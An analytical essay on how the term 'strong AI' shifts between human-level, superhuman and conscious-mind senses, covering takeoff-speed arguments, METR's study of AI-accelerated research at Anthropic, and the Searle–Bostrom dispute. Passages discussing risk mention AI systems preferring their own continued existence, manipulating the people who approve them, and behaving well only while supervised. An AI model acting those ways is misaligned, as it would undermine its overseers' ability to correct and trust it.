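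David Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to superhuman AI was motivational. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might see no advantage in creating successors. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+ (AI beyond the human level), because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

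### Bostrom's ratio

Chalmers's "within decades" covers everything from an afternoon to a working lifetime. Bostrom's 2014 book divides the possible transitions more finely.

| Transition | Time from human level to superintelligence | If human-level AI arrived in January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Superintelligence the same month |
| Moderate | Months or years | Superintelligence probably by the early 2040s |
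| Slow | Decades or centuries | Superintelligence in 2055 at the earliest |

Bostrom expected the transition to be rapid once it began. He wrote the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought optimization power would rise steeply once a system was doing most of the work of improving itself. He also suggested that recalcitrance might be low around the human level because developers could, for example, run the system on many more computers or let it read everything on the internet.

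The length of the gap then depends on how recalcitrance changes along the way. Let I be the system's intelligence. Suppose the system does all the research on itself, so that effort grows in proportion to I, while difficulty grows in proportion to I^a. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I^(1−a), and each doubling of intelligence takes 2^a times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, these are the times for seven doublings, which would make the system 128 times as intelligent:

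| Value of a | Difficulty of further improvement | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Halves with each doubling | Just under 2 years |
| 0 | Stays the same | 7 years |
| 1 | Doubles with each doubling | 127 years |

Nobody knows the value of a, or whether it would stay constant. Bostrom's ratio shows which quantities a forecaster would need to know, but not their values, and the only way to measure recalcitrance is to see how much progress a given effort produces.

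The top row resembles an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and Yudkowsky restated in a 1996 essay, which he later marked as obsolete. Chalmers explains it by supposing that computers double in speed every two years and that AIs running on those computers replace the people who design them. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that one year, the next six months, and all of them together no more than four years. Chalmers points out that physics limits how far such a process can go. A more immediate problem is that a factory has to make each new chip, and factories do not speed up just because the designers think faster.

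*Superintelligence FAQ* describes a scenario of slow transition, in which machines reach average human intelligence but some people remain cleverer than them for another fifty years. During that time, people would work with the machines as equals and have time to test and correct their programming. Strong AI would then exist in the sense of human-level intelligence, but not yet in the sense of intelligence beyond the human level.

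### From an ordinary person to Einstein

Yudkowsky doubts that machines would stay long within the human range, because he thinks the range is very narrow. In a 2008 essay, he observed that people tend to picture intelligence as a scale from the village idiot to Einstein. On a wider scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost at the same point. Their brains are about the same size and have the same parts, and their genes are nearly the same. A machine that rose steadily along this wider scale would seem to go from stupid to superhuman with very little time in between.

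This is a good argument that human brains are alike, but engineers may still find it hard to cross the distance between them. Chess computers took many years to go from beating average adults to beating the world champion. Machines crossed the human range in mathematics more quickly. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored four out of ten for mathematics, and GPT-5 (2025) scored ten. The Riemann proof followed a year later, although Alpöge guided it. Both crossings were in subjects with clear right answers, and both took years, which fits Bostrom's moderate transition better than his fast one.

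Human engineers did most of the work in both cases, and Yudkowsky expects the pace to change when machines do it. He called a machine built for this purpose a seed AI. The definition quoted in *Lossy self-improvement* describes it as designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". These abilities would help it only once it had some intelligence to apply to the task.

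The economist Robin Hanson disputed this picture in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), an exchange of essays that MIRI collected as a book. Hanson thinks that progress usually comes from many small improvements, which different organisations discover and then copy or buy from one another. A single machine working on itself would have to outpace all of these organisations. If Hanson is right, the length of the gap between human-level and superhuman AI depends on how fast a whole industry can grow, and a gap of days is very unlikely.

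### Machines that learn by copying people

Chalmers's doubt about brain emulation applies to other methods that copy humans. Language models first learn to predict human-written text, and a perfect predictor of average essays would write average essays. *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of the paper by Genewein and colleagues, lists among the obstacles to further progress a "Data Wall" and an "Abstraction Barrier", the difficulty of discovering new concepts from raw data. If copying keeps machines near the human level, the gap between human-level and superhuman AI could last for decades, because developers would need a new method and not just a larger model.

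A model can combine what it learns from millions of people, which can give it broader knowledge than any of them, though not necessarily deeper knowledge. Developers also no longer rely only on training models to copy people. When a computer can check the answer, as it can for a Lean proof or a game of chess, a model can try many approaches and learn from the ones that succeed, so no human has to be good enough to show it how. The business website i-scoop describes a version in which a model searches for better answers than it would give immediately, and its developers then train it on the results.

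Copying people may limit AI for much longer in subjects where only people can judge whether an answer is good, such as diplomacy or literary fiction. The gap between human-level and superhuman AI could then be close to zero in mathematics and many years in diplomacy.

Machines that stayed at the human level might still be superhuman as a group. A Chinese news article on the same paper, 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), gives an example in which 1,000 copies of a human-level AI increase tenfold every year. After five years there are 100 million copies, which think a hundred times faster than people and share what they learn. On this account, human-level AI would lead to superintelligence in about five years even if nobody ever made the model more intelligent.

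The five-year figure depends on the number of copies growing tenfold each year. If it only tripled each year, reaching 100 million would take more than ten years. Someone who follows Bostrom's 1998 definition, which excludes organisations because they are not intellects, could also deny that the 100 million copies are a superhuman intelligence.

### No single moment of reaching the human level

Most of these arguments assume that a machine reaches the human level on a particular day, from which its later progress can be timed. That day is hard to identify when a machine's abilities are uneven. The hypothetical machine that scored 300 for mathematics and 60 for learning on the job already exceeds people in total, if the abilities are weighted equally. It would reach the human level at every ability only later, once its learning score rose to 100. Someone who called a machine superhuman based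 on its total, but human-level only when it matched people at every ability, would therefore find that it became superhuman first.

Chalmers similarly notes that a system well below the human level overall could start the process of improvement if it were good enough at designing better systems. By the same reasoning, some abilities could fail to keep up. He imagines that programming ability might be used to produce greater programming ability, and asks how closely it would correlate with the abilities people care about. He suspects that enough of them would improve to make the intelligence explosion interesting, but he treats this as an open question.

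Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, suggests asking how much a field's output would fall if all the people in it stopped work. In farming, output would always have fallen by 100%, because the machinery would sit idle. She calls it "adequacy" when machines can keep a field going at all, however badly. Her standard for full automation of AI research is much higher. The leading company would have to be able to dismiss its entire technical staff and have its rate of progress drop by less than 25%, a figure she admits is arbitrary.

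Her milestones are more useful than "human level" for timing an intelligence explosion because they concern the ability that Good's and Chalmers's arguments depend on. A machine might meet them even if it could not reliably count coffee mugs. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their progress is getting harder to measure.

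### Anthropic's research in 2026

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study by METR of whether AI was already speeding up AI development. A small team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work.

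The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main measure was an index that combines models' scores on many tests, and the result varied with the method. The last column of this table shows how long 20 years of improvement at the old pace would take if the new pace stayed constant.

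| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period | Time for 20 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | About 10½ years |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | About 18 to 7 years |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times | About 14 years |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. This claim is broader than the finding, which concerns tasks with clear goals and may not apply to messier work.

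The team guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (also reported in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but thought that other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. They found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at the company told them of "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

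Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the following year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) That omission matters because the bottlenecks would determine whether the gap between human-level and superhuman AI is one year or twenty.

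In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic's August report that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What a doubling would require

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall rate of progress. She did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and the growth in compute has not sped up, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast to double the total (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. Since AI may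 not be responsible for all of the change, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the speedup from AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so that progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. To make that progress 2 to 3 times faster without more chips, AI would have to multiply the researchers' labour by 4 to 9. The easiest discoveries also come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more help each month. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by roughly 10.

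Her estimate is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the match is only weak support for it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Superhuman AI would then follow human-level AI about as soon as it could without a fast transition in Bostrom's sense. The main reason for doubt also comes from her model. If progress depends on the square root of labour, raising the labour multiplier from 10 to 100 makes algorithms improve only about three times faster, and diminishing returns reduce that gain further. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*,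 compares the situation to Los Alamos, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

A stricter bottleneck would slow progress more. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, a commenter points out that if coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can substitute for the other half, output would only double even if AI made the coding instant. Another commenter reports testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. METR's measurements suggest that no such limit had stopped the acceleration by October 2026, but they cannot show how close the next one is.

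Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. According to Cotra, the company said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. She interprets METR's assessment as showing that the company had already crossed it.

### Self-improvement at Google DeepMind

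Faisal reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that AI systems at Google DeepMind also help researchers design model architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models.

In a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The article adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own, and that he said people would continue to oversee it.

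Even if self-improvement is a major factor in AI progress, that does not show how much progress has sped up, or whether it has. If discoveries keep getting harder, AI's help may be a major factor and still only maintain the old pace. More frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster improvement either, since a company can divide the same progress among more models. Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion in an interview, whereas METR based its estimate for Anthropic on an index of test scores, though that estimate has gaps.

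If AI's help only maintains the old pace of progress, an improvement that used to take 20 years will still take 20. At the doubled rate that METR estimated for Anthropic, it would take about ten. If Cotra's extrapolation held, superintelligence would arrive within a year. AI is already helping to build its successors at both companies, while people still disagree about whether it has reached the human level.

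## How the definition changes what is being claimed

Nobody knows whether the step from human-level to superhuman AI will take one year or twenty, so a claim about strong AI could be true in one sense of the term and false in the other for a long time. Suppose a machine equals people at every intellectual task in 2032, and no machine surpasses them until 2045. The claim "Strong AI will exist by 2040" would then be true if "strong AI" means human-level intelligence, but false if it means intelligence beyond the human level.

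### Which claims are easier to defend

If "human-level" means at least as capable as people, every machine that exceeds people is also human-level, but not every human-level machine exceeds people. The chance of strong AI by any given year is therefore at least as high under the human-level definition as under the superhuman one. A forecaster who gives superhuman AI a 30% chance by 2040 and human-level AI only 20% is inconsistent.

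A claim about every strong AI is easier to defend if "strong AI" means only machines that exceed human intelligence. Under the human-level definition, "any strong AI would be uncontrollable" also covers a machine about as clever as an ordinary office worker, and a single such machine that its owners could reliably switch off would refute the claim.

| Claim | Easier to defend in | Reason |
|---|---|---|
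| Some strong AI will exist by 2040 | The human-level sense | A machine that only equals people would be enough |
| No strong AI will exist by 2040 | The exceeding sense | A machine that only equals people would not refute it |
| Every strong AI would be uncontrollable | The exceeding sense | Machines that only equal people don't have to be uncontrollable |
| Some strong AI would be uncontrollable | The human-level sense | An uncontrollable machine at either level would be enough |

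Someone who wants to argue that strong AI is both close and uncontrollable will be tempted to define it as human-level intelligence when predicting its arrival and as intelligence beyond the human level when describing its danger.

The table holds only if both senses of "strong AI" compare machines with people in the same way. A forecaster could consistently expect superhuman AI before human-level AI if they judged "superhuman" by a machine's total score but "human-level" by each ability separately.

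On the "approximately" reading, no machine is both human-level and superhuman, so the existence of one kind doesn't imply the existence of the other. If one version of a model was well below human level and the next was well above it, there would never have been a human-level machine. Someone who had predicted "no strong AI this century" would then be right, even if many superintelligent machines existed. A machine could also be strong AI for only a few months, until its developers improved it beyond the human range.

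### Whether strong AI is possible

The human brain is the best evidence that human-level AI is possible, because it shows that the laws of nature allow a physical object to have human-level intelligence. Chalmers's argument from brain emulation relies on this, and its conclusion covers only machines equal to a brain. To argue for intelligence beyond the human level, Chalmers needs the other two premises of his broader argument.

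Brains show that a physical system can be more intelligent than the average person, since some people are. But nobody has ever been better than the best human at every task, so brains don't prove that such a system is possible, and that claim needs another argument. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) argues that if engineers can reproduce the patterns behind scientific reasoning in synthetic materials, the resulting machines should have large advantages over people in speed and size. This is plausible, and chess programs show that human players were nowhere near the limit in at least one field. But it is an argument about engineering, and someone could reject it while accepting everything that brains prove.

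Arguments that strong AI is impossible also apply to only some senses of the term. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems to argue that human beings are more sophisticated than any machine. If he was right, machines can neither equal people nor surpass them. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could ever emulate human thought. But Chalmers points out that both men allow the brain to be a non-computational mechanical system. Penrose thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. An artificial device that used the same processes might then be strong AI in the human-level sense, but it would not be strong AI in Searle's sense, because its intelligence would not come from running a program.

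Searle's argument rules out "strong AI" only in the sense of a computer that has a mind. The man in the Chinese Room answers as well as a native speaker, so the example gives no reason to think a computer must perform below the human level.

Some impossibility claims concern a method rather than the goal. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Even if this is true, it leaves open what a system could do after learning from images or from checking its own attempts at mathematical proofs.

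"Possible" is ambiguous too. The philosopher Luciano Floridi considers what he calls "true AI" logically possible but "utterly implausible". *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (Floridi, 2015) illustrates the difference with two remarks. "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being" involves no contradiction, but it isn't worth taking seriously in the way that "I could be sick tomorrow" is when the speaker already feels unwell. Floridi considered true AI as implausible as the butterfly remark. His reason was that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it, not least because people understood so little about their own brains.

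Engineers have built very capable systems without understanding the brain, so Floridi's reason now looks weak for the two capability senses. It is stronger for the mind sense, which is closer to what he meant. His examples of true AI were film characters such as HAL 9000, and he expected ordinary machines to outperform people at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster".

### Whether it is near, and whether it is dangerous

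A short gap between human-level and superhuman AI does not mean that either is near. If human-level AI arrived in 2150 and superhuman AI in 2151, the transition would be fast, but people alive today would be unlikely to see it. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he expected superhuman AI to follow soon after. MIRI compares this view to believing that quantum computers would quickly transform computer security without believing that they will arrive soon.

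Searle missed this distinction in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He described the book as a warning that people "will soon have intelligent computers", followed by vastly more intelligent ones. Bostrom did expect the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be quick. But MIRI quotes him as being less confident that human-level AI would come soon than the experts in a then-recent survey. He thought they gave too little probability to late dates.

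If strong AI means a machine with a mind, machines can become more capable without bringing it any closer. Rehak (2021), in *The Language Labyrinth*, treats "strong AI" and AGI as the same thing, a human-like intelligence that includes consciousness, intentions and perhaps emotions. Someone using this definition could truthfully tell a worried accountant that strong AI was nowhere in sight, even as an unconscious machine took over the accountant's work.

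"Strong AI is dangerous" may mean that strong AI would be dangerous if it existed, or that people actually face this danger. Floridi grants that a superintelligence would put people in deep trouble if one appeared, but jokes that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse would be even worse. That is a fair reply to anyone who argues only that strong AI would be dangerous if it existed. To show that people face a danger, one must also show that strong AI is reasonably likely to exist, and the evidence for that is different for human-level intelligence than for intelligence beyond the human level.

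Which sense is meant also affects how bad the danger could be. A machine about as capable as a skilled criminal could commit fraud or break into computer systems, and its owners could run many copies of it. People have long experience with skilled criminals but none with anything that outthinks everyone. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), many scenarios in which AI threatens humanity assume AGI that is at least human-level, "if not outright superintelligence". The paper argues that current and near-term systems could also add to existential risk by making other threats worse. If so, AI can be dangerous without being strong AI in any sense.

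Writers on AI risk do not always make clear how much harm they mean. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. The paper proposes reserving "existential risk" primarily for human extinction. Otherwise, a writer could show that human-level AI might cause a serious disaster, and a reader could conclude that it might kill everyone.

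### An argument that changes sense halfway

Consider this argument:

1. Strong AI is likely by 2040.
2. Strong AI would escape human control.
3. Therefore, people are likely to lose control of AI by 2040.

The argument is valid if "strong AI" means the same thing throughout. But the usual evidence for an early date, such as forecasts of when machines will do human work, concerns human-level AI, while the usual reasons for expecting a loss of control concern machines that can outthink the people in charge of them. If "strong AI" means human-level AI in the first line and superhuman AI in the second, the conclusion does not follow without another premise, that if human-level AI exists by 2040, superhuman AI will too. Arguments about an intelligence explosion are attempts to support that premise, but using one name for both kinds of machine hides the need for it.

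Some invented figures show how much the definition can matter. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance of human-level AI by 2040, where "human-level" means at least human-level, and that in half of those cases AI also becomes superhuman by then. Suppose the chance of losing control is 0.2 if AI becomes superhuman and 0.02 if it stays at the human level.

| What happens by 2040 (invented figures) | Chance | Chance of losing control in that case | Product |
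|---|---|---|---|
| No human-level AI | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-level AI that stays at that level | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| AI that becomes superhuman | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.066 |

Someone who confuses the two senses multiplies the chance of human-level AI by the risk from superhuman AI and gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, nearly twice the correct figure of 0.066.

The same confusion can make the risk look too small. Someone who imagines strong AI as a competent colleague might apply the lower risk to every case and get 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012, less than a fifth of the correct figure.

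If q is the share of human-level cases that go on to superhuman AI by 2040, the correct figure is 0.6 × (0.02 + 0.18q). Using one term for both stages gives 0.12. That is close to the correct figure for a forecaster who is nearly certain of a fast transition, since a q of 0.9 gives about 0.109. But a q of 0.25 gives 0.039, so 0.12 is about three times too high. Two people who agree on every other number in the table could differ by this much because they expect different takeoff speeds.

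Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a similar fault in what they call the standard argument for existential risk from AI, though the word that changes its meaning is "intelligence". They reconstruct the argument from the work of Bostrom, Russell and others:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
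2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, but at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end.

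Müller and Cannon doubt that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout would rescue the argument. A machine with general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals and change them, as people do. For example, a person brought up to spend their life counting grains of sand might come to see that as pointless. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never become a threat. AlphaGo is superhuman at reaching the goal its designers gave it, but it has no information about the world beyond Go, and Müller and Cannon ask how such a program could ever act outside the game.

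The point about reflection weakens the argument less than it seems to. The argument requires only a serious chance that a superintelligence would have goals that are bad for people, not that every level of intelligence be compatible with every goal. A machine that can revise its goals might still keep harmful ones or adopt worse ones. Häggström (2021), a mathematician who has made similar arguments, agrees that the reconstruction captures an important part of how many researchers think, but replies that the argument survives the objection.

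In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online post inviting discussion of their paper, Müller and Cannon say they have shown only that the argument as they reconstructed it is invalid, not that AI poses no existential risk. A commenter objects that their premise about control, "It would be out of human control", sounds like a certainty, and believes that most people who worry about the risk don't consider it certain. The three-line argument about strong AI has the same weakness. If its second line said "might escape", that line would be easier to defend, but the conclusion could no longer say that loss of control is likely.

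### Searle's review of Bostrom

Searle's review *What Your Computer Can't Know*, published in The New York Review of Books in October 2014, applied the reasoning behind the Chinese Room to superintelligence. He argued that computers are not conscious of anything, so they literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". A superintelligence that set out to destroy people would need a real desire to do so, which in his view an unconscious machine can't have. He concluded that superintelligent computers rising up on their own are not a real danger. He accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human in sight, but the motive would then be the programmer's.

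Searle said much the same about chess. Garry Kasparov knew that he was playing chess and that a knight was threatening his queen. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, knew neither of these things, so in Searle's view it did not literally play chess.

Searle responded to a claim about ability with a claim about minds. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. In an endnote, Bostrom disagrees with Searle and thinks a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", or thoughts that are really about something. But he considers the question irrelevant to his book. MIRI points out that Searle mentions neither the definition nor the endnote.

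Bostrom and Searle talked past each other partly because "intelligence" has more than one meaning. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes one concept of intelligence as a set of cognitive functions that researchers can describe mathematically, and another that ties intelligence to consciousness. Bostrom can call an unconscious machine superintelligent under the first concept, while Searle can say that the same machine has no intelligence under the second.

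Searle had foreseen the reply that behaviour is what matters. He agreed that it doesn't matter whether a computer is conscious if it only has to fly aeroplanes, drive cars or win at chess. But he wrote that if people fear "a maliciously motivated superintelligence", the malice has to be real.

In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) answers that Searle has it backwards, because the danger lies in what a machine does. Computers that drive cars can already kill people, which is why Google had put so much effort into making its cars safe. Hibbard expected far greater dangers from computers that ran the whole world economy and kept everyone constant company. Most of the dangers he lists do not require malice. For example, a machine might alter the people whose approval it is supposed to earn.

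MIRI's reply quotes Russell, who says he is worried about machines that make high-quality decisions rather than about "spooky emergent consciousness". If a system controls many things but its instructions mention only some of them, it will often push the rest to extremes to do as well as possible on the ones mentioned. For example, suppose a machine runs a dam and is told to maximise income from electricity, but not to care about the river downstream. Even with no hostility towards the fish, its best plan might be to leave the river dry for most of the day and flood it every evening, when prices are highest.

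MIRI also gives the real example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when its faulty code made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes. This shows that software can do serious damage without any motive, but it is only weak evidence about superintelligence because the firm could still turn the software off.

These replies defeat Searle's conclusion as he stated it. Even if unconscious machines cannot be malicious, they could still be dangerous if they can do harm without malice. Bostrom's main worry was a machine indifferent to people.

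Searle had already used the Chinese Room argument against a forecaster, in his review of an earlier book by Ray Kurzweil. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, Moravec (1999) complained that Searle was using the "hoary" argument again.

### Could a machine without a mind have motives?

A better case for Searle's view than his own is that arguments about dangerous machines depend heavily on words such as "goal" and "prefer". Russell, for instance, writes that any sufficiently capable system "will prefer to ensure its own continued existence" because that helps it to complete its task. Whether a machine would do so depends partly on what it means for a machine to have a goal.

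Searle distinguishes observer-independent things, which exist whatever anyone thinks about them, from observer-relative things, which depend on conscious people. He gave information as an example in his reply to a letter from Floridi in The New York Review of Books. In a conscious mind it is observer-independent, but in a book or a temperature gauge it exists only in relation to the people who use it.

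A computer's goals might be observer-relative too. "The program wants to win" would then be only a convenient summary of the moves it makes. The summary helps predict the program's next move but gives no reason to expect it to behave like a person who wants to win. A person determined to win a chess match would object to being removed from the room, whereas a chess program doesn't resist being unplugged, and making it better at chess doesn't change that. On this view, anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will protect itself needs to show that its goals would affect what it does outside the task it was built for.

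This is a reasonable demand, but meeting it does not require a conscious machine. Researchers can study whether a system keeps pursuing an outcome when circumstances change, or works around attempts to stop it, without knowing whether the system feels anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats situational awareness the same way. Researchers can check whether a model recognises that it is being tested and whether it then behaves differently. An unconscious system that could recognise tests and adjust its behaviour might behave well under supervision and badly without it.

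Some readers who care about the risks of AI have found Searle's defence hard to follow. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, Forumite (2022) asked the EA Forum whether many of its members would be wasting their time if Searle was right. A commenter replied that Searle compares human thought with a laptop's spell-checking program and concludes that no computer could have psychological states. The commenter did not see how a comparison with one simple program could show that, or how it could rule out "motivation" in the sense Bostrom's argument requires.

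Searle's argument would also matter if some abilities required consciousness. MIRI concedes that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan or to understand other minds as well as people do. If so, and if no program could produce consciousness, no program could become a superintelligence. But Searle cannot easily argue this, because the Chinese Room depends on the premise that a system could answer perfectly without understanding anything.

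Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* sympathetically summarizes Searle's view that computers have no will, so they endanger people only when people misuse them, as people can misuse fires and nuclear reactions. But fire can also spread without anyone wanting it to, so the comparison is not very reassuring.

### Are these disputes only about words?

Many disagreements about strong AI come from different definitions. *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) gives a way to check which of them are merely verbal. It begins with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "goes round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind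 it and to its left. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so they disagree only about what "goes round" means.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises only because the parties disagree about what some word means. His test is to ask them to state their disagreement without using the word. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. Otherwise, at least part of it was real, and they can argue about that part directly. If the two sides define the word differently, they can replace it with two new terms, such as "strong AI₁" for human-level machines and "strong AI₂" for superhuman ones, and see whether they disagree about either.

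Suppose two forecasters disagree about whether strong AI will probably exist by 2040. If they restate their forecasts without using the term, both might give a 60% chance of a machine that equals people and a 30% chance of one that surpasses them. In that case, they disagree only about what "strong AI" means. But if one gives a 10% chance of a machine that equals people while the other gives 60%, they disagree about the technology itself.

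The dispute over whether AI has already reached human-level general intelligence looks mostly verbal by this test. Chen and colleagues could accept every score that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, including the zero for storing new memories, and still call it generally intelligent, because their definition allows gaps. The substantive disagreement is about whether particular tests measure what their designers claim, which both sides could argue about without using the term "AGI".

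Agreement can also be merely verbal. Two politicians might both support a treaty to ban strong AI, one to protect jobs from human-level machines and the other to prohibit only superintelligence. They would discover their disagreement when someone had to draft the treaty. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the illusion of consensus. Chalmers makes an exception for laws and contracts, where a dispute about a word can matter in its own right because people's rights or money depend on the answer.

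Chalmers also recommends applying the test to claims made by one person. Without the phrase "strong AI", the argument about losing control would begin, "Machines that equal people are likely by 2040. Machines that far surpass people would escape human control." Most readers would notice that the argument doesn't explain how machines would get from equalling people to far surpassing them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that disagreements about terms such as "strong AI" and "AGI" often reflect different values, which seems to conflict with calling them verbal. Chalmers's discussion of the dispute over Pluto suggests how both views could be right. Astronomers who argued about whether Pluto was a planet agreed about its size and orbit, so he considers the dispute verbal. But they also disagreed about how people ought to use the word "planet", which was a real question about science and culture.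 Similarly, researchers who agree about what a machine can do may disagree about whether "strong AI" should refer to the goal of their field, because they disagree about what the field should be trying to build, which they can argue about without using the phrase.

Searle and Bostrom disagree about what might happen, as well as about words. If they stopped using "intelligence" and "motivation", they could agree that unconscious machines can fly aeroplanes and beat people at chess, but they would still disagree about whether such machines could cause a catastrophe that no human being intended.

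They would also disagree about whether a computer could be conscious, and the test cannot settle whether that disagreement is verbal. If two people who disagree about whether mice are conscious stop using the word "conscious", they can still argue about whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. Without those phrases too, they may have no words left for their disagreement. Chalmers thinks it could still be more than verbal, because consciousness is one of a few concepts so basic that no simpler terms exist for stating the dispute. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that once people have settled what a system can do, such as what it can tell apart and report, any further question about its consciousness is empty. If Dennett was right, people who agreed about everything a machine could do and how it worked would have nothing left to argue about when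 deciding whether it was strong AI in Searle's sense. If Chalmers is right, one of them could still be wrong about whether it had a mind.

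## What forecasts show when the definition changes

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance by 2116 when asked about every occupation instead of every task. Forecasters rarely use the phrase "strong AI", but people who say that experts expect it by a certain year have usually taken the date from a question like one of these. The choice of question can change that date by decades.

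The surveys questioned different people in different years, so comparing them does not show how much the wording matters. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 41% of the 123 people who answered a poll at a 2006 conference thought machines would never "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". In the paper's own survey, about six years later, only 4% ticked "never" when asked by what year machines would have an even chance of doing most human jobs. The words "every other aspect" may explain the difference, but so may the audience, the date or the earlier poll's multiple-choice format. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to put different wordings to the same people, or to groups picked at random from one sample.

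### One group of people, several milestones

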